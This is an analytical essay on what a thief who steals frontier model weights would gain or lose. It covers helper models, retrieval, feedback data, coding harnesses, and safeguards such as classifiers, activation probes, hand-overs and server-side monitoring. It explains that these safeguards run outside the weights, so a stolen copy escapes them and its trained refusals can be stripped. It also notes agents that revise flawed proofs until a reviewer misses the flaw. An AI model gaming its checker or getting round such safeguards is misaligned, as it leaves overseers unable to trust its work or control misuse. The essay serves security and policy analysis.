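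Google's examples from its own set of 100 research problems suggest that tools and review helped. In a problem about tilings, the system converted the question into a form that standard solver software could handle, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Deep Think, which uses more computation, tried to solve it by theory alone. Another problem depended on the exact wording of published theorems, which the system looked up. In a third, reviewers caught logical errors similar to those the other models had made. None of this required secret knowledge, and a thief could add similar tools to a stolen model.

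More agents don't help with every problem. The system solved three Tier 4 problems that no earlier system had solved, but failed on two that at least one other system had solved. Occasionally, an agent that can't repair a flawed argument keeps revising it until the reviewer no longer detects the flaw. This is worse than a fixed error rate, because each revision gives the reviewer another chance to miss the mistake. At other times the agents never agree, and the argument gets worse as they continue.

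Zheng and colleagues built the system with standard commercial models and no custom training, so a thief would mainly need to write software to rebuild it. The thief might lack Gemini Deep Think, which the system can call for proofs. If Deep Think runs on the same weights as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the thief needs only its method and enough computing power, but if it has its own weights, the thief would have to do without it.

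### Replacing the missing models

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe a shift towards harnesses that use different models for planning, coding or checking. ChatGPT's ordinary text chat has moved away from combining models, but the wider product still uses many.

The clearest examples of helper models involve sound and pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) lists a voice model for paying customers, GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time. Since September it has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions. A thief with Astra would therefore have a model that can handle the searches and harder questions in a voice conversation, but would still lack the voice model. ChatGPT Images 2.5 makes and edits pictures, and dictation uses another model to turn speech into text. The classifiers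 are often separate models too, but a thief has little reason to replace them.

Open-weight models exist for most of these jobs. No public test seems to have replaced a frontier product's helper models one at a time, so the last column below is my estimate.

| Missing model | Possible replacement | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small, cheap language model | An open-weight model, or the stolen model with less reasoning | Little on easy requests, though costs may rise |
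| Stronger model from the same developer | Repeated attempts with the stolen model | Possibly large on the hardest tasks |
| Judge or reviewer | The stolen model itself, or ordinary tests | Small for code with good tests, uncertain elsewhere |
| Dictation | An open-weight speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper | Small for clear speech, larger with noise or mixed languages |
| Live voice conversation | Speech recognition, the stolen model and speech synthesis in sequence | Longer delays and clumsier interruptions |
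| Image generation and editing | An open-weight image model such as FLUX | Usable pictures, but probably less precise edits |

The estimate for dictation is low because progress there seems gradual. OpenAI reported that its June 2026 model made at least 10% fewer word errors than its predecessor in the main languages it tested. If the older model got 50 words in a thousand wrong, a model with 10% fewer errors would get 45 wrong. Someone dictating a short message might not notice the difference.

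Trained checkers are harder to assess. AlphaCode 2 used a model tuned to score candidate programs, and a thief who took only the model that writes programs wouldn't have the scoring model. The thief could use the stolen model to judge its own answers, as Land did with GPT-5.2, but a model that generates a wrong answer may also rate that answer as correct. Losing a trained checker would probably matter most in work with no quick test of success, such as a long proof or a legal argument.

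A thief could also buy the missing services from their developers without losing quality. But the developers could monitor those requests, so the thief would lose part of the advantage of running a private copy. That might be acceptable for speech and pictures, since the thief could send only the audio or image request and keep the rest of the job on the stolen model.

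## What can the product look up that the weights do not hold?

A deployed assistant can search the web, open a user's files and recall earlier conversations, and much of what it finds isn't in the weights. A thief can replace web search quickly, because several companies sell it and anyone can download a research agent that uses it. Customers' private files and past conversations are harder to replace, because they are stored on other servers and a stolen model gives no access to them.

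The weights also lack information from after the model's knowledge cutoff. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists June 2026 as the cutoff for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Even on launch day, the model needed search for anything from the previous four months. A stolen copy would become more out of date every month. The thief could look up new facts, but wouldn't get the skills that the developer trains into the next version.

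### How retrieval works

Suppose a user asks which countries have raised their minimum wage this year. The model outputs a tool call with one or more search queries, and the harness sends them to a search service.

The service doesn't read the whole web at that moment. It searches an index, which it built earlier by downloading pages with a program called a crawler and splitting them into passages. A keyword index records which passages contain each word. A dense index relies on an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The service turns the query into a vector q in the same way and can then score each passage d by

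s(q, d) = q · d / (|q| |d|)

Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Ranking sorts the passages by this score. Web search engines also use other signals, such as a page's age and how often earlier users clicked on it.

The harness puts the best passages into the context, each with a label for its source, so the answer can include facts that were never in the training data. The model writes the labels beside its claims, and the product turns them into links. The model can still misread a passage it cites. On hard questions, the model reads the first results, writes better queries and searches again, sometimes many times.

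Much of a search product's ability therefore comes from the weights, which determine what queries it writes, which pages it opens and how it interprets the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular passages in 512,000 to a million tokens of text, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A thief with Astra could get by with a cruder ranking method, because the harness could give the model far more text and let it find the useful part.

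### Where a product looks

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists memory, files, search results and connected tools among the things that Claude Opus 5 reads. More fully, a product may draw on

- an index of the public web
- content that the developer pays to use, such as news archives or market data
- accounts that the user has connected, such as email and a calendar
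- memory of the user's earlier conversations
- an organisation's own documents and databases.

Memory software is easy to separate from the memories it stores. OpenAI has given Codex an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows, much like the log that Fox and colleagues built for puzzle games. A thief could write similar software, but could not use it to recover what a particular customer told ChatGPT last year.

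An agent also needs more than a login to use a company's documents. With access to a sales database, it may still lack basic definitions, such as whether "revenue" in one column includes refunds. OpenAI is reportedly building a data platform, Athena, in which a company sets shared definitions so that agents have less to guess. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, which summarises the press report, adds that at least one customer found OpenAI's current data-analysis agent not accurate enough. This part of the product therefore seems unfinished even at OpenAI.

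### How much lookup adds

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Developers often report scores with and without tools, and the difference is a rough measure of what a model loses when it can't look anything up. The first two rows below come from a table that Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, copied from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The coding site CodingFleet copied the next three from an Anthropic table of June 2026. The last row gives DeepSeek's own figures, as quoted in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

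| Model | Without tools | With tools | Share kept without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 71% |

The losses are smaller than I expected for a test of specialist knowledge. The weights of the best models now hold much of that knowledge. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Go Deep*, OpenAI's o1 scored only 9.1% without tools in early 2025. Exam questions leaking into training data could explain some of the rise since then, but probably not most of it.

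Lookup also makes up for weaker weights. DeepSeek's open-weight model with tools scored about the same as Fable 5.1 without them.

In these figures, "with tools" means more than search. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of third-party notes, describes the set-up for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The model could search, fetch pages and run code, and it could use up to 3 million tokens with regular compaction. Some of the gain probably came from running calculations, which a thief can do with an ordinary Python interpreter. Anthropic also blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers. DeepSeek doesn't describe its tools in detail, so its larger gain might partly reflect looser rules.

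The scores aren't very stable either. Claude Fable 5 gains 7.7 points from tools in Anthropic's June table and 6.0 in its September table. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often confuse scores for the full exam with scores for its text-only part.

BrowseComp is a much harder test of a model without search. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) says that human trainers wrote its 1,266 questions and its creators confirmed that ChatGPT at the time couldn't answer them, with or without browsing. OpenAI reports 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its table has no scores without browsing, so we can't calculate the gain from browsing. But the questions depend on obscure facts scattered over several pages, and a model answering from memory would probably fail most of them.

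The 91.5% doesn't seem to depend on the ChatGPT app. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its developer interface, and says the prompts and tools may differ from ChatGPT's. A thief would still need a good search service to get near that score.

### Rebuilding a research product

In February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes a report on what it finds. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gave itself 24 hours to reproduce the product and described the result in *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025). *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica* (Tom's Guide) reports that the copy scored 55.15% on the GAIA benchmark, compared with 67.36% for OpenAI's original. After about a day's work, the copy reached 82% of the original's score, although it failed 37% more questions.

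The copy was poor at operating web pages, and Hugging Face hadn't attempted any training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's product ran on a version of its o3 model trained by reinforcement learning for web tasks. A thief who had stolen that model would have had the training already and would have needed only a better browser, so the 82% probably understates what a thief could have recovered in the same time.

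By 2026, open research agents had come close to commercial ones on some tests. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tested an agent from the software company LangChain, also named Open Deep Research, on 24 professional research cases. The agent ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash and bought its web searches from the service Tavily. It scored about 57% overall, compared with 52% for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research. The same DeepSeek model scored 45% with the researchers' own, simpler framework, so a thief could benefit from downloading LangChain's agent instead of building a simple one.

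This isn't a win over the best commercial products, because o3 is an old model. The comparison may also be uneven, because *DRBench Pro* reports the same o3 scores in its main results, and it's unclear whether o3 was tested on the same 24 cases or a larger set.

Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only* compares models that all ran as ReAct agents in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 52.1%, while the open-weight GLM-5.0 and Kimi K2.5 scored just over 50%. *Deep Research of Deep Research*, a survey from the same month, also concludes that open-weight agents lag behind closed ones, but not by a significant amount.

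That seems too generous for difficult web searches. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that this open-weight model solved 66.0% of a 200-question sample of BrowseComp as a single agent, and 68.5% when several agents shared the work. The best closed models scored above 90% later that year. On open-ended research questions, the paper attributes one gap to shallow searching, in which a model relies on what it learned in training instead of looking further. Such habits come from training, so a thief with frontier weights would largely avoid this weakness of open-weight models.

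A thief can buy web search as a service. The agents in *DAGent* (2026), for example, use Serper to search the web and Jina to read pages. For BrowseComp-Plus, which *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes as a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, they instead search that collection locally with an open-weight embedding model. A thief who worried that a search company might notice unusual queries could search a private collection the same way, but it would lack recent pages.

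A stolen model should adapt easily to a new search service. *DAGent* trained its models on the fixed collection and then tested them on live web searches without further training, which it describes as standard practice.

### Does feedback from use give a lasting advantage?

A product with many users also collects evidence about which results and answers they find helpful. Rivals can't download this evidence, and some regulators and economists think it protects the leading company. Most of the research is about web search.

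A simple calculation suggests where the advantage should lie. If n people see a search result and a share p of them click on it, the standard error of the estimated click rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.3, the error is 20 percentage points after five views, 4.6 after a hundred and 0.46 after ten thousand. A small search engine soon gathers enough data on common queries, but it may never receive a rare query often enough to do the same.

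*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues) found that a small search engine could match Google on certain types of query. The overall difference in quality came from rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic. An experiment that kept the small engine's algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data confirmed that data was behind the difference. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (Liu, McAfee and colleagues, 2017) followed queries that were new to two major search engines and found that the ranking improved as clicks accumulated. It also points out that learning slows with each additional click, so a serious competitor might gather a useful amount of click data fairly easily.

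Habit also accounts for some of the leader's position. Search Engine Journal reports a study of 2,354 internet users in which some Google users were paid to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and a third of them chose to stay with it. Evidently, those people had been using Google for some reason other than finding Bing's results worse. But most of the group didn't stay with Bing, so the study doesn't show that the two search engines are equally good.

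I think a thief loses little capability here at first. Anyone who buys web search also benefits from the user clicks that shaped its ranking. A private index would lack that benefit, and the difference could be noticeable because agents tend to write long, specific queries that few people have typed before. The stolen weights already reflect whatever feedback on the assistant's answers the developer had used in training, so the thief misses only what the developer learns from customers afterwards.

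That later feedback could still matter over several years, especially for qualities that benchmarks measure badly, such as whether people find an answer clear. The near-tie between open and closed models on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that a huge customer base isn't necessary for answering exam questions, but it is weak evidence about everyday usefulness.

### Lost capability and lost customers

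Whether a missing source makes the stolen model less capable depends on whose work it is doing.

| Missing source | What the thief can use instead | What the thief loses |
|---|---|---|
| Web index | Bought search, or a private index | Little capability with bought search |
| Licensed content | Free sources and ordinary subscriptions | Some capability in fields that rely on closed databases |
| Customers' files and connected accounts | The thief's own files and accounts | All ability to do those customers' private tasks, but nothing on the thief's own work |
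| Customers' past conversations | A new memory that starts empty | Mainly commercial value |
| Future feedback from use | Feedback from the thief's own users, if any | Mainly commercial value at first, some capability later |

The clearest example is data in connected accounts, such as a customer's email. An assistant can read that email only because the customer has granted permission, which the email service can check on each request. A thief would not pass that check even with the weights and a perfect copy of the connecting software. The thief could, however, connect the same model to their own email in an afternoon.

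A thief without the developer's content licences would lose less capability than one might expect, because a personal subscription would often give access to the same articles. Developers sign licences partly to use material lawfully and at scale, and a thief may not care about either. The thief would lose more in law, finance or medicine, where an important database may be expensive and may block automated reading.

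Past conversations affect convenience more than ability. Someone who has used an assistant for two years might find a rival with identical weights tiresome for the first few weeks, because it wouldn't know their projects or preferences. The rival's owner would find it harder to win that customer over, but the rival would handle a new problem just as well once the customer had explained it.

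## Which parts of the product restrict what the model will do?

Most parts of a product add capability, so a thief is worse off without them, but safeguards stop the product from doing things the model could do. Developers train some of these restrictions into the weights, so a stolen copy has them too. It doesn't include the classifiers, access rules and monitoring that run outside the weights. In restricted fields such as cybersecurity and biology, a thief could therefore get more from the stolen model than the public gets from the product.

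### Refusals in the weights

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of questions about making biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how well this training works by itself. With no classifiers and no system prompt, 94.7% of the model's responses to clearly harmful requests in seven languages were harmless. With the system prompt from Claude's chat product, the figure was 99.5%.

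The system prompt, which isn't in the weights, cut failures from 5.3% to 0.5%. It also made the model slightly too cautious, raising refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects from zero to 0.34%. The 5.3% figure probably overstates the danger, because Anthropic graded strictly and counted some answers that discouraged drug use as failures.

Training is less effective against people who deliberately try to get round it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested an older Claude model on prompts written for that purpose. The model alone refused 14% of them, and the model with classifiers refused over 95%. Newer models may do better alone, but in that test most of the resistance to deliberate misuse came from the classifiers, which are separate from the model's weights.

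### What a classifier reads and when it acts

Sharma and colleagues used two classifiers, both language models tuned to recognise forbidden content. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the model generates it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the server stops the reply. Another language model generated the training examples, following a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. The list permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not purifying restricted chemicals.

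Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that reads both sides of the conversation together, because a reply can look innocent apart from the question. It starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token anyway. If a is the list of activations, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

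p = σ(w · a + b)

where w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

The probe screens every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

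The probe uses the model's activations, but its parameters w and b aren't part of the model, which runs without them. A thief's copy of the model would produce the same activations, but the probe wouldn't be there to check them.

### What classifiers cost

The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including their own version of the 2025 system.

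| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design uses little compute because the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in 2025. The rate is only about a third lower than that of the rebuilt version of the older design, and two of the other designs refused less than the last design. These figures count all refused requests, some of which probably should have been refused, so wrongful refusals may be rarer.

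These drawbacks are small because the classifiers in the comparison target a narrow subject, mainly weapons capable of mass casualties. Restrictions on a whole field affect far more people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the June 2026 announcement of the previous pair of models, reported only that safeguards intervened in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. This figure is an upper limit, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of requests. Still, Anthropic expected the restrictions to frustrate some users.

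Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because legitimate and dangerous research can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. In August, a retrained classifier reduced biology interventions by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday medical and educational questions. Fable 5.1 then had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session, partly because Anthropic changed its rules to let the public model look for vulnerabilities in source code.

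### Blocks, warnings and hand-overs

The simplest response to a flagged request is a hard block, which ends the conversation. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI may instead pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex and ask the user to review the next action before the task continues. The same check in the developer interface stops the task.

Anthropic's Fable models usually pass flagged requests to a weaker model. In Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 handles flagged cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 handles flagged biology requests. The user gets an answer, often a good one, but without the main model's full ability in the restricted field. Anthropic does the same with suspected distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs.

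Anthropic tells users about these hand-overs, but it did not originally plan to disclose every restriction. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Fable 5's system card described limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible hand-over to Opus 4.8.

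### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced two products on 1 September 2026 that share identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for the general public. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted, all in the United States at launch. Someone who stole Fable 5.1's weights would therefore also have the model behind Mythos 5.1.

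Fable 5.1's cybersecurity rules allow secure coding, fixing known flaws and searching source code for new ones. They redirect requests to write exploits or to search compiled programs for flaws, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Requests for biology research and development still go to the Opus models. This withholds useful capabilities from the public as well as dangerous ones. For example, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 chosen targets, a common early step in developing drugs, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15%.

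OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. At launch, the public version reviewed code for security and patched it, but refused more advanced tasks such as creating proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI planned to offer less restrictive safeguards within weeks through Daybreak, its programme for expanding access to cyber capabilities.

The two Claude products share the same weights, so the difference between them has to come from outside the model. What a thief would gain from Astra's weights is less clear, because OpenAI describes its protections as a combination of changes to the model and monitoring around it, and doesn't say which of them produces the refusals. Any refusals that come from training would still be in the stolen copy at first.

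### Recovered shares above 100%

In a rare direct comparison of the two Claude products, Anthropic ran both in Claude Code at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks in engineering and science. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A thief whose harness worked as well as Claude Code would have a recovered share of 109% (60.9/55.8) relative to Fable 5.1, the public product.

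The gap is only about twice its margin of error, so chance may account for some of it. But its direction is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its safeguards probably lowered Fable 5.1's scores. The benchmark doesn't test dangerous abilities, so if the gap is real, the safeguards were restricting ordinary technical work that resembled something riskier.

The recovered share should be much higher in offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that its classifiers fired consistently across all its cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1, but the newer Opus 5 allows a rough comparison. In a test of writing exploits for known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. If Opus 4.8 is no better than Opus 5 at this, the recovered share would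 be at least 187%.

Mythos 5.1 apparently got that score with its trained refusals intact. Those refusals cover plainly harmful requests and evidently leave much of the model's ability at dual-use work untouched. So even an unmodified stolen copy could do more than the public product in some fields.

When the product blocks a task completely, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. Astra scored 100% without production safeguards on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working exploits. If the public version refused every task in the test, the thief's advantage would be 100 percentage points, but the recovered share could not be calculated.

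For a mixture of tasks, the result depends on how many of them fall in restricted fields. Suppose that a share q of someone's tasks triggers a hand-over, that the weaker model does s times as well on those tasks as the main model would, and that the thief's harness gives r times the main model's normal performance. If all the tasks are otherwise equally hard, then

recovered share = r / (1 − q + qs)

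If r = 95% and s = 60%, the recovered share is 96% when 2% of tasks are restricted, so the safeguards hardly matter. It rises to 119% when half the tasks are restricted. It reaches 100% when an eighth of the tasks are restricted and the product hands them over, or when a twentieth are restricted and the product blocks them.

All these shares are fractions of the public product. A vetted customer with Mythos 5.1 already has most of what the classifiers withhold, so a thief would have little or no advantage over that customer. A thief would have an advantage over everyone else because the stolen weights come without the classifiers, which strengthens RAND's case that the weights are the most important thing to protect.

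### What disappears with the developer's servers

Classifiers judge one conversation at a time, but some misuse is visible only across many. In June, Anthropic began requiring all traffic to its Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It relaxed the requirement in September for eligible business customers while it prepared a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic aims to make bypassing its safeguards slow and costly enough that it can catch misuse before it spreads, but it doesn't expect to prevent every bypass.

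That approach depends on requests passing through servers the developer can monitor. If the developer finds misuse, it can close the account or retrain a classifier. It can also withdraw the model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, within days of launch, after the US government issued an export-control directive, but a stolen copy would have kept running.

Someone using a stolen copy wouldn't need to pass Anthropic's vetting either. The trained refusals would be the only restriction left, and, as Nevo pointed out, the thief wouldn't have to keep them.

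Losing some safeguards would hurt the thief, though, because they protect the user from the agent's own mistakes. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful or unintended actions, with and without Auto-review, a check on an agent's actions that OpenAI uses in Codex. The check reduced bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra, whose training had already removed most of them. A thief running Sol on valuable systems would therefore have good reason to build a similar check, but Astra's weights would already provide most of the protection.

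## How hard is the surrounding software to rebuild?

A coding agent's harness seems fairly easy to rebuild well enough for the model to solve about as many tasks as before. Working harnesses range from about a hundred lines of code to several hundred thousand, and much of the extra code is for safety, convenience and cost control. The parts that depend on a private model's training, on other models or on customers' data take longer to rebuild, or can't be rebuilt at all.

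In March 2026, an accident gave outsiders the harness of a leading product without the weights, which is the opposite of a weight theft.

### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and normally scrambles the code to make it hard to read. On 30 March, version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that translates the scrambled code back into the original. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an intern at a blockchain company decoded the files and published more than 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Anthropic soon withdrew the package, but other developers had already made more than 40,000 copies.

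Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that the leak didn't include the model's weights. Anthropic said it exposed no credentials or sensitive customer data. The source code of an early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares a circulated copy of Claude Code's source with ten other coding harnesses. Claude Code's basic design is ordinary. All eleven harnesses use hand-written agent loops, and all search code by file name and text rather than with an embedding model.

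Claude Code has more elaborate parts around that loop. Each of its 43 tools has its own permission checks, and some tool definitions load only when the model needs them. A main agent can also hand subtasks to other agents, which have their own tools and share a memory.

That memory has three levels. A short index stays in the context and points to files of notes, which the agent opens when it needs them. Transcripts stay on disk, where the agent can search them for particular lines, much as Fox and colleagues' agent searched its log of puzzle games.

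Compaction also has three stages. Claude Code first shortens old tool results. Near the context limit, it writes a structured summary of 20,000 tokens. Finally, it compresses the whole conversation and adds back recently used files (up to 5,000 tokens each), current plans and relevant instructions. A competent engineer could build something similar from this description alone, and the source supplies settings that would otherwise take trial and error to find. Simpler methods were already public. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) describes the summarising code in Aider, an open-source coding agent.

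The leaked source includes the prompts that the program sends from the user's machine, so outsiders could read those too. They could not read anything that Anthropic's servers add later, and they got only the local part of features that depend on those servers. Such features include a managed code-review service and skills (reusable sets of instructions) that sync from Claude's website, according to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes compaction as partly server-side too, but compaction mainly requires a model to write the summary, and a weight thief already has a model.

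### Did rivals gain from it?

Nolan pointed out that competitors could use the code to improve their own products. But there seems to be no public test comparing a rewrite of the leaked code with the original, and the number of copies doesn't measure how well any of them work.

Barbaste and colleagues did find rivals imitating Claude Code more closely between April and July 2026. Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, which are points where a customer's own script can run, and added a way to import Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands, an open-source agent, added support for Claude Code's plugin format. This is weak evidence that the leak helped, because customers write hooks and plugins, so rivals could see those conventions without the leak. The changes make it easier to switch products but don't necessarily help an agent solve more tasks.

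Rivals may have had little to gain from the leak, since METR and imec both found little difference between Claude Code and other harnesses. The main evidence against this is AgencyBench's results for Anthropic's agent kit. A company that had copied a useful detail would also have good reason not to announce it.

### A measured rewrite of Codex

In the closest thing to a controlled rebuild, Wang and Sengupta (2026, *From Translation to Superset*) used a language model to translate Codex from Rust into Python at JP Morgan Chase. The intensive phase took three days in March 2026. The 648,000 lines of Rust became about 41,000 lines of Python, or 53,000 in a later count.

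They then ran both versions with GPT-5.4 on 80 tasks from each of two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original Codex | Python version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 56 solved (70.0%) | 59 solved (73.8%) | 105% |
| Terminal-Bench | 38 solved (47.5%) | 34 solved (42.5%) | 89% |

Chance could easily explain both differences. On Terminal-Bench, both versions solved 25 tasks, only the original solved another 13, and only the rewrite solved another nine. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to nine would occur about half the time.

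The first Terminal-Bench run scored zero because the test used a crude connection between the model and the terminal instead of the full agent. Running the full agent raised the score to 31.3%. Wang and Sengupta then found that the program described its shell tool in a form that OpenAI's server rejected, so every request fell back to an older interface. Fixing this raised the score to 35.0%. Repairing the conversation history made no difference. The next fix dealt with a missing search tool and with Python packages that some tasks needed and that installing the agent had disturbed. It raised the score to 45.0%. After one more repair and a complete rerun, the final score was 42.5%.

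Fixing these faults required no knowledge of a secret method, but some were hard to see in the code. For example, tests of individual functions missed the rejected tool description, which was discovered because the rewrite scored much lower than the original. Comparing a copy with the real product would therefore help a thief repair the harness as well as the chat template.

This is still easier than rebuilding an unpublished harness, because Wang and Sengupta had the original source to translate. A thief with one of OpenAI's models wouldn't need to translate anything, since Codex is free to download. A thief with a Claude model could start from the leaked code, although it would be an old version.

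### Small harnesses and large ones

mini-SWE-agent shows how little software a coding agent needs. Barbaste and colleagues put it at roughly 100 lines: a loop, a prompt template, one command-line tool, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. OpenHands is far more elaborate. It stores events permanently, can carry out several actions in parallel, and can even run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) inside it.

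On SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent's reported results are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times its size. Barbaste and colleagues caution that these figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so they can't isolate the effect of the harness. The earlier comparison avoids part of that problem by running one model, Opus 4.5, under three generic harnesses, and the scores were nearly the same.

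The benchmark is also a poor guide now. Dan and colleagues explain that the best models have saturated it and may have seen its older tasks in training. A model that has memorized a fix could reproduce it under almost any harness, which would make small harnesses look better than they are.

Results on the repaired SWE-bench Pro are more convincing. The open-weight Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in the small mini-SWE-agent harness, while GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in Codex. The models differ, so this doesn't measure the value of Codex, but the small harness can't have lowered Kimi K3's score much. Pi and OpenCode are finished harnesses, but they wouldn't install on some of the test machines until Dan and colleagues added missing system packages.

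*SWE Atlas* (2026) provides the best evidence for the larger products. Its tasks require an agent to explore a codebase thoroughly before doing anything else. It reports notable improvements when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran in Codex and Claude Code instead of mini-SWE-agent. The models also explored, searched and ran code roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much in those products.

Some of that advantage may come from training inside the product. But better prompts and search tools could also lead a model to explore more, and a thief could add both. A thief who used mini-SWE-agent unchanged might get considerably worse results on these tasks.

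Grok 4 also did much better in its developer's software. Zhang and colleagues cite scores on SWE-bench Verified of 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in xAI's own harness, so SWE-agent recovered 78% to 81% of the score in xAI's harness. They also cite the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and saw the agent's success rate rise from 80% to 100%. Copying every feature of a large product may therefore not help a thief.

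### Thirty-five releases under one model

If years of work on a harness created an advantage that outsiders couldn't match, we would expect newer releases to beat older ones with the same model. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this over a shorter period in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, using Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent. They ran 35 successive releases with the same open-weight Qwen model on their own server. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, for 3,500 attempts.

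The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, averaging 30.5%, with no significant upward trend. One of the earliest releases had the best score. The average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Later releases started with a prompt about 8% longer and called the model 18% more often.

A single update could change token use sharply. One release, which rewrote the search tools and changed how tool results appeared to the model, used 52% more tokens than the previous day's release but still solved 26% of tasks. Another more than doubled token use while the share of tasks solved rose from 26% to 33%. Both releases had passed all the project's automated checks, which didn't measure how well the agent worked.

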